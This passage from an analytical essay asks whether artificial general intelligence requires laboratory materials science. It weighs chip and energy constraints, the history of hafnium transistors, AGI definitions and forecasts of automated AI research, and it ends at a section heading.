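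Yann LeCun, another prominent advocate of learning from video, also treats it separately from materials science and chemistry. In a conversation with James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He brings up materials science and chemistry later, when Manyika asks which sciences AI might help. Hassabis's original plan for DeepMind similarly put intelligence first. McDowell (2026) reports that he described it to investors in 2010 as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else."

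### Whether simulators and software are good enough

If experience is what matters, AI can get plenty of it without a laboratory. Models can run code, operate computers, act in simulated worlds and hear from users whether their advice worked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a single unreleased model. 机器之心 attributes AI's speed in mathematics largely to proof checkers, which can judge the answers. This supports Fedus's belief in the value of accurate scores, but it also shows how far AI can get without scores from experiments.

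User feedback is a weaker substitute for physical experiments when it only records which answer people prefer, as with early ChatGPT. Silver and Sutton distinguish between an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it and a user who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted. The user's report gives the developer free evidence about the physical world.

Sutton and Khurram Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, argue that the world is so much more complex than any program that a simulator will always leave out most of it. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed replied that engineers have to keep repairing the simulation when it doesn't match the road, and that an AI should learn to build and correct its own simulators.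 Javed's approach may be better, but the cars still show that a model can do most of its learning in simulation if someone occasionally checks it against reality.

Fedus and Çubuk give a similar answer. Çubuk told Physics Today, in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, that for solid-state physics "theory and simulations are not enough". Still, Fedus told Foody that the founders chose materials partly because good simulators exist for many of them. They chose superconductivity partly because the temperature at which it starts depends mostly on the crystal itself, and less on defects and grain structure, which simulators handle badly.

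This answer is convincing for materials science. The databases disagreed about the stability of many of the Florida targets, and only furnace experiments could show what would form. The answer is less convincing for general intelligence, because an AI could learn from whether its code runs or its students pass without knowing any materials science.

### What the founders claim about AGI

Fedus told Foody that creating an AI scientist requires actually doing science, and that testing ideas in the laboratory is non-negotiable, but this claim is about AI scientists rather than AGI. Asked about AGI on the No Priors podcast, he said it was a fallacy to think of "intelligence as a scalar", meaning a single quantity that rises in every field at once. A model can be world-class in some area of mathematics and then do badly when someone slightly changes the questions.

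Fedus also said that AI was starting to improve itself at software engineering "now-ish", and that AI research would follow. Research is slower because each experiment can take many hours on expensive processors. He thinks neither kind of progress would make a system suddenly understand biology, because each field needs its own cycle of trying things and learning from the results.

The claim that AI must learn from physical experiments to discover materials is weaker than the claim that AGI requires such experiments. It allows AI to become extremely good at software and AI research without a laboratory. The stronger claim follows only if an AGI must be able to discover materials and can't acquire this ability after becoming generally intelligent. The first assumption is reasonable if the standard for AGI is the ability to do ordinary research. The second is doubtful, since chemistry students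 are already generally intelligent before they learn experimental skills in a laboratory.

The founders are also cautious about how much laboratory training would help in other fields. Fedus said that modelling quantum-mechanical systems accurately doesn't help much with fluid dynamics, even though both are physics. Çubuk is somewhat more hopeful. He suggested to Latitude Media that rewarding a model for scientific results might make it better at forming hypotheses and handling unfamiliar problems, but presented this as an open question. The company's first model, Periodic Neon, is designed for the narrower task of interpreting X-ray diffraction patterns.

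Fedus's own thought experiment makes it hard to see laboratory experiments as necessary for AGI. The machine he imagines is a superintelligence before it has run any experiments, even though it can't choose between its hypotheses.

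## The view that better chips and energy supply require new materials

Even if a model could become generally intelligent without experiments, someone would have to build the computers it runs on. AI has improved largely because developers have used more computing power, which depends on chips and electricity. If today's chips and power stations can't support enough computing power for artificial general intelligence, building it will first require better materials.

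The link between computing power and AI progress is well supported. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names computing power, data and more efficient algorithms as the main causes of past progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. The link between computing power and new materials is weaker, and much of it depends on timing.

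### Why heat limits stacked chips

Stacked chips are one example of technology that could benefit from a new material. According to Discovered Materials, most of the energy that AI chips lose goes into moving data between memory and logic, and stacking shortens the distance the data travels. But in a stack cooled from the top, heat from the lower chips has to pass through everything above them, including the silicon dioxide insulation that keeps the wires from short-circuiting.

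The temperature difference across a layer equals the heat flow per unit area times the thickness, divided by the thermal conductivity. Suppose four identical stacked chips each give off 100 watts per square centimetre, with ten micrometres of insulation between neighbours. The lowest layer of insulation carries one chip's heat, the next carries two chips' and the top one carries three chips'. If the insulation conducts 1 watt per metre per kelvin, about as well as glass, the temperature differences across the layers are 10, 20 and 30 °C, so the bottom chip runs 60 °C hotter than the top one. At 20 watts per metre per kelvin, the gap is only 3 °C. Each added chip therefore makes cooling harder, though this example exaggerates the problem because memory gives off less heat than logic and metal connections carry some of the heat away.

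Discovered Materials calls for a new insulator with a thermal conductivity of at least 20 W/m·K and a dielectric constant below 10. A higher dielectric constant lets neighbouring wires store more charge, which wastes energy whenever a signal switches. Diamond easily meets both requirements, but growing good diamond normally takes temperatures that would ruin a finished chip's wiring. Chip makers therefore need an insulator that they can deposit as a thin film without damaging the layers underneath. So far, AI models have been much better at proposing candidates than at working out how to make them.

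The hoped-for gain of 10 to 100 times also applies only to the energy for moving data. If moving data uses 80% of a chip's energy and that amount falls tenfold, the chip needs 28% as much energy as before, so the same electricity supports about 3.6 times as much computing. A hundredfold reduction would raise this only to 4.8 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold every year. On these assumptions, a successful stacked chip would match a little over a year of that growth.

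### Where materials enter the feedback loops

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, described three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods that run on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which are used to train better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

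Materials research matters mainly for chip technology, and even there designers can gain a lot by rearranging circuits made of familiar materials. Software needs no new materials, and chip production mostly needs larger amounts of known ones. An AI developer could therefore benefit from the software and chip production loops, and from part of the chip technology loop, without anyone discovering a new material.

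### How hafnium got into transistors

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on an electrode called the gate controls the current in the silicon below. A thin insulator separates the gate from the silicon, and for almost 40 years it was made of silicon dioxide. Shrinking the transistor meant thinning the insulator, and by the mid-1990s chip makers worried that too many electrons would leak through by quantum tunnelling. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) reports that at a thickness of about one nanometre the leakage approached 100 amperes per square centimetre.

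The gate's performance depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. A high constant therefore helps in the gate, unlike in the insulation between wires. Carlton Osburn, who directed a research centre on the problem, estimated that the hafnium-based insulators had a constant six to eight times that of silicon dioxide. At six times, a layer six nanometres thick has the same capacitance as one nanometre of silicon dioxide but lets far fewer electrons through.

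Intel began looking for a replacement around 1996. In 1997 two industry consortia funded Osburn's centre at North Carolina State University, where researchers from 14 universities evaluated hundreds of combinations of insulator and electrode. By May 2004 Intel had chosen its material and planned to use it in 2007, according to *Intel's Breakthrough in High-K Gate Dielectric Drives Moore's Law* (2004). The first product came out in November 2007, about 11 years after the research began. When IBM announced its own version in January 2007, it cited "more than 10 years of effort", Semiconductor Today reported.

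Chemists had known about hafnium oxide since the 1920s, so none of that time went into discovering it. Such a long gap between discovery and use is fairly common. *Chemical Synthesis and Materials Discovery* (2022) describes many compounds that had no important use until several decades after they were first synthesized.

Most of the work was making hafnium oxide function inside a transistor. Insulators of this type had defects that trapped charge, so a transistor's behaviour drifted over time. Silicon gate electrodes were a poor match for hafnium, so Intel replaced them with two different metals. A high-temperature manufacturing step could drive metal into the insulator, so Intel changed the order of production to add the metal gate last. An AI that had suggested hafnium oxide in 1996 would have shortened the search but left most of these problems unsolved.

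### How long new materials usually take

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found no consistent way of measuring how long new materials take to reach the market (*Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation*, 2016). Scott, Walsh and colleagues then used NIST's framework to interview more than 100 industry experts for *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (2018). They estimated an average of 10.2 years from the start of a project to a material's first commercial use, and asked how much time better data, models and shared tools could save.

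| Stage | Average now (years) | With better data and tools (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Development | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Manufacturing | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Deployment | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Total (before rounding) | 10.2 | 6.6 |

These are experts' judgements, not records of actual projects, and they vary a lot. The average was 12.5 years for the computer and electronics industry, but 8.4 years for electronic and photonic materials across all industries. Hafnium's 11 years falls between these averages. About ten projects start for every material that reaches the market.

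Some materials reach the market much faster. Neodymium magnets were discovered in 1984 and entered commercial production in 1986. NIST's *A materials genome ecosystem* says that General Electric used data and computer modelling to develop jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, while the metals in Apple's watches took about two. A watch case is easier to change than a transistor because fewer other parts depend on it. Musso (2005), in *Beating the System*, found that plastics likewise took longer to enter products with complicated supply chains.

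New materials for energy supply face the same delays. Scott and colleagues estimate 11.1 years for energy storage materials and 14.9 for photovoltaic ones, with a range of about 6 to 25 years for photovoltaics. Better solar cells or batteries would make power cheaper, but a data centre can run on the kinds of solar panel, gas turbine and nuclear reactor that companies already know how to build. A shortage of electricity may therefore be due to too few power stations or grid connections rather than a lack of new materials.

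### Whether existing chips will be enough

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concluded in April 2025 that computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency could plausibly keep growing at close to their historical rates for about five years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by roughly 1,000 to 3,000 over five years. Some of that growth would come from better chips, but any new material in the chips of 2030 is probably already well into development.

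An average materials project that starts in December 2026 would reach the market in early 2037. If growth in computing power stopped in 2030, the new material would arrive about seven years too late to prevent that, though it might help growth resume.

AGI requires new materials only if better software and more chips of known kinds aren't enough to reach it. That is possible, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In the simplest models, AI progress depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computing power, so a tenfold software gain is worth as much as ten times the chips.

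*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a good reason to doubt that better software could make up for stalled hardware. Some of the most important improvements, such as the switch to the transformer (the design behind modern language models), help much more at large scale. Developers who kept scaling up gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, far more than those who stayed small. An improvement may also look modest in a small trial, so researchers with limited computing power might miss it. If so, a shortage of chips would slow software progress too.

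### Whether research stalls on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers need both ideas and computing power to test them. If careful thought can replace many tests, a large number of AI researchers could make rapid progress without any new chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thought can replace tests using the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another.

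Suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. If the elasticity is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort slightly less than doubles, no matter how capable the extra researchers are.

Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that labour replaces computing power easily. But research on larger models may need larger experiments, so they also counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. With that measure, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that labour can't replace experiments.

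The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and the authors had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a contrary estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1. These are how much algorithms improve with more research effort (about 1), how much gains in AI capability add to research effort, and how much capability rises with better algorithms (about 6.5). Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would therefore have to raise research productivity by more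 than about 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6, though they think the figure is rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also models software progress on a fixed stock of chips. It explicitly leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of computing power for training or experiments could block progress, so it can't rule out that such a shortage would matter.

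Even the pessimistic results only weakly support the claim that AGI needs new materials. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort but doesn't reduce it to zero, so algorithms keep improving, though without the runaway growth of an intelligence explosion. Slow progress could still reach AGI. The stock of chips also isn't fixed, since factories can keep producing more of the current kinds.

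### Which delays AI could shorten

AI could help most with discovery and design, but that stage takes only 2.6 of the average material's 10.2 years. If AI made this stage instantaneous and changed nothing else, the average material would still take 7.6 years. If the later stages also sped up as much as Scott and colleagues' experts thought possible, the total would be about five years.

Qualification is one of the hardest parts to speed up. Companies test a new material for compatibility and unexpected failures before they rely on it, and Musso reports that Intel required 12 to 18 months of such testing. Engineers can age samples faster with heat and high voltage, and AI could help them choose the tests and interpret the results. But they still have to watch real devices for long enough to catch slow changes, like the drift that trapped charge caused in early hafnium transistors. One executive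 also told Musso that no one wants to be the first buyer of a new material, though many want to be the second.

Factory tooling also takes time. Before the switch to hafnium, Scientific American reported that chip makers would have to add several manufacturing steps, and that early chips would probably cost more and have more defects. AI might trace those defects to their causes sooner, but someone would still have to build and install the machines and run enough wafers to find the defects. A material that works with existing equipment would avoid much of this work.

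The experts Scott and colleagues consulted in 2018 were imagining better databases and models, so they may have underestimated what AI can do. An AI that could run most of a company's development work, redesign its production line and direct robots to rebuild it might shorten the later stages much further. But an AI with all those skills would probably be close to AGI already, and it would have had to reach that point on chips made from older materials.

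## The view that general intelligence is cognitive and laboratory work is one use of it

Many definitions of AGI describe general intelligence as a set of broad mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and learning, which people apply to whatever work they take up. These definitions don't mention experiments. A lawyer who retrains as a chemist learns new facts and techniques, but uses much the same abilities to learn them as she used in law. On this view, an AGI might discover materials, but skill at doing so, like skill at legal work, isn't part of general intelligence.

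Psychology offers some support for this view. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have used a century of such results to sort mental abilities into a few broad groups. The best-known grouping is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns into a test for AI.

### The abilities of a well-educated adult

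Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in mental work as a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains worth up to 10 points each, so a score of 100% means AGI. Their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) are now mainly of historical interest.

| Domain | An example of what it tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Giving the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule | 8 | 9 |
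| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding to a list of numbers and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the plot of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Noticing that Napoleon never fought in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
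| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judging whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Drawing circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's score is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 earned both points for deduction but only two of the four for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples). The test is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. People grade the answers, so two graders can reach different totals.

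Chemistry makes up very little of the score. Science is worth two points out of 100, and if physics, chemistry and biology count equally, chemistry is worth about 0.7. GPT-4 already had full marks for science. A system that knew no chemistry would fall just short of 100%, but it would lack only the chemistry that students learn from a textbook.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical abilities such as motor skill and touch, because they want to measure a mind and not its sensors and motors. They also exclude specialised know-how with economic value, since no well-educated adult has the combined skills of every profession. They separately list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research without people, and "Replacement AI" could do almost every job better and more cheaply, including physical ones. Although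 engineering and producing a pandemic pathogen would take considerable laboratory skill, they count an AI that can do this as a separate milestone from AGI.

The choice of weights is debatable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no lasting memory lacks something essential to intelligence, whereas a slow system can still learn and reason. He suggests weighting the domains partly by how strongly each correlates with general intelligence in people. His example gives 14% to reasoning, 13% to knowledge and 7% to memory storage. Applying those weights to the published scores raises GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, which is odd given that Reynolds objects to missing memory. The weights make almost no difference to how much chemistry counts, since science would be worth 2.6 points instead of two.

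Reynolds's other complaint, which matters more for laboratory work, is that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system only once, so a high score may not last. He proposes teaching a model something, then testing it in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. A materials project needs that kind of memory because a chemist who forgot last week's failures would repeat them. A model can keep a notebook, as people do, but Reynolds distinguishes aids that extend an ability from those that hide the lack of one.

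The zero for memory storage also exposes a weakness in the cognitive view. Abilities go together in people, so someone with good general abilities could probably learn chemistry. This pattern isn't reliable in AI, as GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile that would be very strange in a person. A high score on general tests is therefore weaker evidence that an AI could learn a laboratory science than that a student could.

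### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published a similar scheme in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine these, problem solving and social cognition.

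They propose measuring a system in three stages:

1. Test it on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an outside party should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

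There is no total score, so excellent reasoning can't make up for poor memory. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before concluding anything, because no practical sample covers everything people can do.

Science has a larger place in this list of abilities than in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. The full list includes "knowledge discovery" under problem solving, meaning the ability to come up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. But it compares AI with ordinary adults, few of whom have designed an experiment. The list also includes controlling a body or robot, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. It leaves touch and smell for later because their importance for intelligence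 is unclear.

Creativity isn't one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues think it is hard to measure objectively, because people disagree about whether a new idea is good, and prefer to test abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking. Hassabis, who ran the company when the paper came out, gives originality much more weight in his own test. A system could do well on the company's framework without coming close to being able to discover relativity.

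A 2023 DeepMind scale grades AI systems against skilled adults. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults and an "expert" system at least the 90th. Physical abilities make a system more general on this scale but aren't a prerequisite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as the competent level, which it describes as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Because this definition covers only most tasks, a system could meet it and still be very poor at chemistry.

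### Important science from narrow systems

AlphaFold, like DENDRAL, is very good at one scientific task without being generally intelligent. Its database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, but King points out that this kind of prediction doesn't involve choosing a question, forming an explanation or designing a decisive experiment. *From AGI to ASI* rules out AlphaFold as a superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain.

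Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that generality is the wrong goal. They think humans are specialists who don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but cheap software easily beats him, so in their view he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. They would rather build AI that can *learn* to beat humans at anything important and do tasks that humans can't do at all.

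The argument about the word "general" is not very damaging, since Hendrycks and colleagues could call their target "human-level AI" and change nothing else. The distinction between learning a task and already being able to do it is more useful. If an AGI only has to *do* what an educated adult can do, it needs no laboratory skill, since hardly any such adult can make a new compound. But it must be able to learn to do ordinary research if the standard is what an educated adult can *learn*.

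François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles for testing abstract reasoning, also defines intelligence by learning. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his measure, which is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By that measure, a model that already knows all of chemistry isn't necessarily more intelligent than one that knows none and learns it quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues also discuss Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to work out its rules, as a scientist does, but these environments are mathematical objects and don't have to include laboratory equipment.

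### Definitions that bring science back

Hanna and Bender (2025) note in *The Myth of AGI* that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". They regard AGI as a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the economic definition for a different reason, that narrow technology can also be worth a great deal. The iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, so they also reject a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

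Discovering materials is economically valuable, but it is a tiny part of all economically valuable work. Chemists and materials scientists held roughly 90,000 of about 155 million US jobs in the mid-2020s, or 0.06%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They earn about one and a half times the average wage, so their share of wages is about 0.09%. Adding chemical and materials engineers, laboratory technicians and chemistry lecturers brings the share of jobs to between 0.1% and 0.2%.

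Wages may understate the value of this work, because a good discovery benefits many people who never pay the discoverer. But even if chemists' and materials scientists' work were worth fifty times their wages, and everyone else's were worth exactly what they earn, it would make up only about 4% of the total value of all work. An AI could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without doing any materials science. It would probably need to do a lot of physical work, such as nursing, building and driving, but those jobs don't require knowing how to make a superconductor.

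The same figures show that DeepMind's framework requires little ability to make discoveries. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would contain, on average, less than one chemist or materials scientist, so a system could outscore everyone in the sample at designing chemistry experiments and still be worse than a professional.

Some definitions do require discovery. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents, "innovators" that can help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. An AI at the fifth level should therefore be able to invent, but the invention could be a new algorithm or proof rather than a material.

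*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the definitions that forecasters use and lists the automation of scientific research separately from human-level ability. To count as research automation, a system must match or exceed human experts across the whole process, from hypothesis to experiment. Holden Karnofsky proposed a similar threshold in 2021, but for AI that transforms the world, which need not be AGI. The paper's preferred definition of AGI is closer to "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Chemist and materials scientist are two of the about 830 occupations counted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

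A definition of general intelligence could also bring in science by requiring physical ability. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets a more ambitious goal, physical AGI, which covers systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world and adjust to what happens. The survey lists scientific experimentation as an application, along with manufacturing, infrastructure and household services, even though this is the definition one would most expect to require laboratory work.

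| Definition of AGI, or of a related goal | Scientific reasoning? | Original discovery? | Laboratory action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's abilities | Yes, at textbook level | No | No |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties | Yes | Yes, but only compared with ordinary adults | No, though motor control is on the list |
| *From AGI to ASI*: median human on most cognitive tasks | Probably | No | No |
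| High-level machine intelligence: most professions | Probably | No | No, but other physical work |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Probably | No | No, but probably other physical work |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit test | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's fourth level: innovators | Yes | Yes, in some field | Not specified |
| Hassabis: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Yes | Yes, at Einstein's level | No |
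| Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills | Only as a skill to learn | No | No |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments | Yes, in effect | Only of an environment's rules | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: learning to beat humans at anything important | Must be able to learn it | Must be able to learn it | Must be able to learn it, if it is important |
| Research automation | Yes | Yes, at expert level | Yes |
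| Physical AGI | Some understanding of physics | Not specified | Physical action, with laboratories as an application |

Nearly every definition in the table requires some scientific reasoning. Only research automation clearly requires an AI to carry out experiments, and forecasters usually treat it as a different threshold from AGI. The definitions differ mainly on whether an AI must make discoveries, and much of that difference is about whether to compare AI with a typical person, a professional or a genius.

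### OpenAI's announcement that AGI had arrived

These differences began to matter in practice on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left others to judge for themselves. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. This definition is vaguer than the one in its charter.

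Days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and more or less "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). Brockman partly agreed, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, but Brockman said this was no longer the case. Siegler thinks Brockman was using the term for marketing.

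Astra's strengths fit the cognitive view. OpenAI designed it to work inside software, and its demonstrations included laying out a circuit board, formatting a contract and drafting a tax return. It scored high on science tests that didn't involve running a laboratory. If Brockman is right, AGI arrived while laboratories like the A-Lab still needed people, so automating materials science wasn't a necessary step.

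Brockman's judgement is weak evidence for that conclusion. He was launching a product, and he gave a personal opinion, not a result on a test like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, mainly because of gaps such as memory. Three months after Brockman's announcement, Hassabis judged roughly the same generation of models by a different standard and still said that AI lacked the consistency and originality he requires.

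### Deciding what AGI is doesn't show how to build it

Goldfeder and colleagues think a good definition should also guide research. They argue that aiming for adaptability points towards world models and self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data. But this argument depends mostly on the claim that a system needs strong assumptions about the world to adapt quickly, and little on the definition itself. Someone could accept their goal and still think that large language models will reach it first.

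Materials science is in the same position. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as requiring lasting memory, and they suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience could provide it. Their definition doesn't establish whether that will work, or what experience the model should learn from. Suppose developers found that models learned to remember and use new information over several weeks only after training on long series of real materials experiments. Materials laboratories would then be necessary for building AGI, even though the definition doesn't mention them. Conversely, someone who agrees with Hassabis that an AGI must make great discoveries could expect it to acquire that ability entirely from mathematics and code.

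## The view that AI will automate its own research first and physical science later

Many forecasters expect AI to take over the work of designing and training AI before it takes over chemistry. It could then build better versions of itself, which could learn whatever earlier models lacked, including materials science.

### Why AI research might come first

To test an idea in AI research, such as a new way of adjusting a model during training, someone writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares their automatically computed scores. This all happens on computers, so an AI agent can do it without robots or a chemist. Unlike a better battery, which doesn't help anyone find the next one, a change that works may make the next model a better researcher.

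AI experiments aren't always fast. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at an AI company in which each team does one small training run a week. ZrPt₅Si also spent about a week in the furnace. But an AI team can debug its idea on a much smaller model first, and other teams can use the processors while that team writes code. A chemist usually can't learn what a week at 1000 °C will do by heating a smaller sample for ten minutes.

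Waiting for training runs still limits how much AI can speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI better than any human coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but software progress only about five times faster. Someone would still have to wait for the runs, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

They expect those decisions to be harder to automate than the coding. A developer can check code with tests, but can't easily check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Similarly, a program can grade a trained model but not the choice to train it. As one remedy, they suggest asking a model whose training data end six months ago to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then, a less demanding version of Hassabis's relativity test. They gave a 30% chance that getting from superb coding to superb research would take a scientific advance, not just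 better training tasks or more computing power.

### What the forecasters' milestones require

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The group's forecasts use a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Forecast, and when they made it | Physical science required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | None |
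| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) | None |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Does AI research vastly better than the best human | November 2027 (April 2025) | None |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) | Expert reasoning about it |
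| Artificial superintelligence | Does every cognitive task vastly better than the best human | April 2028 (April 2025) | Reasoning far beyond the best chemist's |

The date for the automated coder comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and was estimated before the much shorter timelines forecast in November. The two dates from 2025 are based on the assumption that AI would overtake the best human coders by March 2027.

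The first three milestones concern only AI research. Chemistry first becomes relevant with top-expert-dominating AI, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also describes as AI that can automate all white-collar work. A materials scientist's planning, calculation and interpretation count as white-collar work, but loading a furnace doesn't. This milestone therefore requires ability in physical science, at least by definition, but none of the milestones requires mastering it as a step along the way. The 2025 forecast also assumes no increase in the computing power used for training, so it doesn't depend on new chips.

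The weak point in this view is the step from automating AI research to automating everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people working without AI would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence. They thought the AI would make software progress 250 times as fast, which would shorten the 95 years to about four and a half months. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of their forecast, quotes their estimate that one part of this gap, extending superhuman ability from AI research to all cognitive tasks, would be about half as big a jump as going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one.

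Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If one of the 95 years were spent waiting for furnaces and measuring samples, and AI couldn't shorten it, the other 94 years would still take about four and a half months, but the total would be more than 16 months. If the wait were five years, it would make up nearly all of the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier describes progress in software, so applying it to the whole gap assumes that an AI can learn expert chemistry from existing data and from experiments that already exist or run on computers. That may be true, but Periodic Labs disputes it.

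### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

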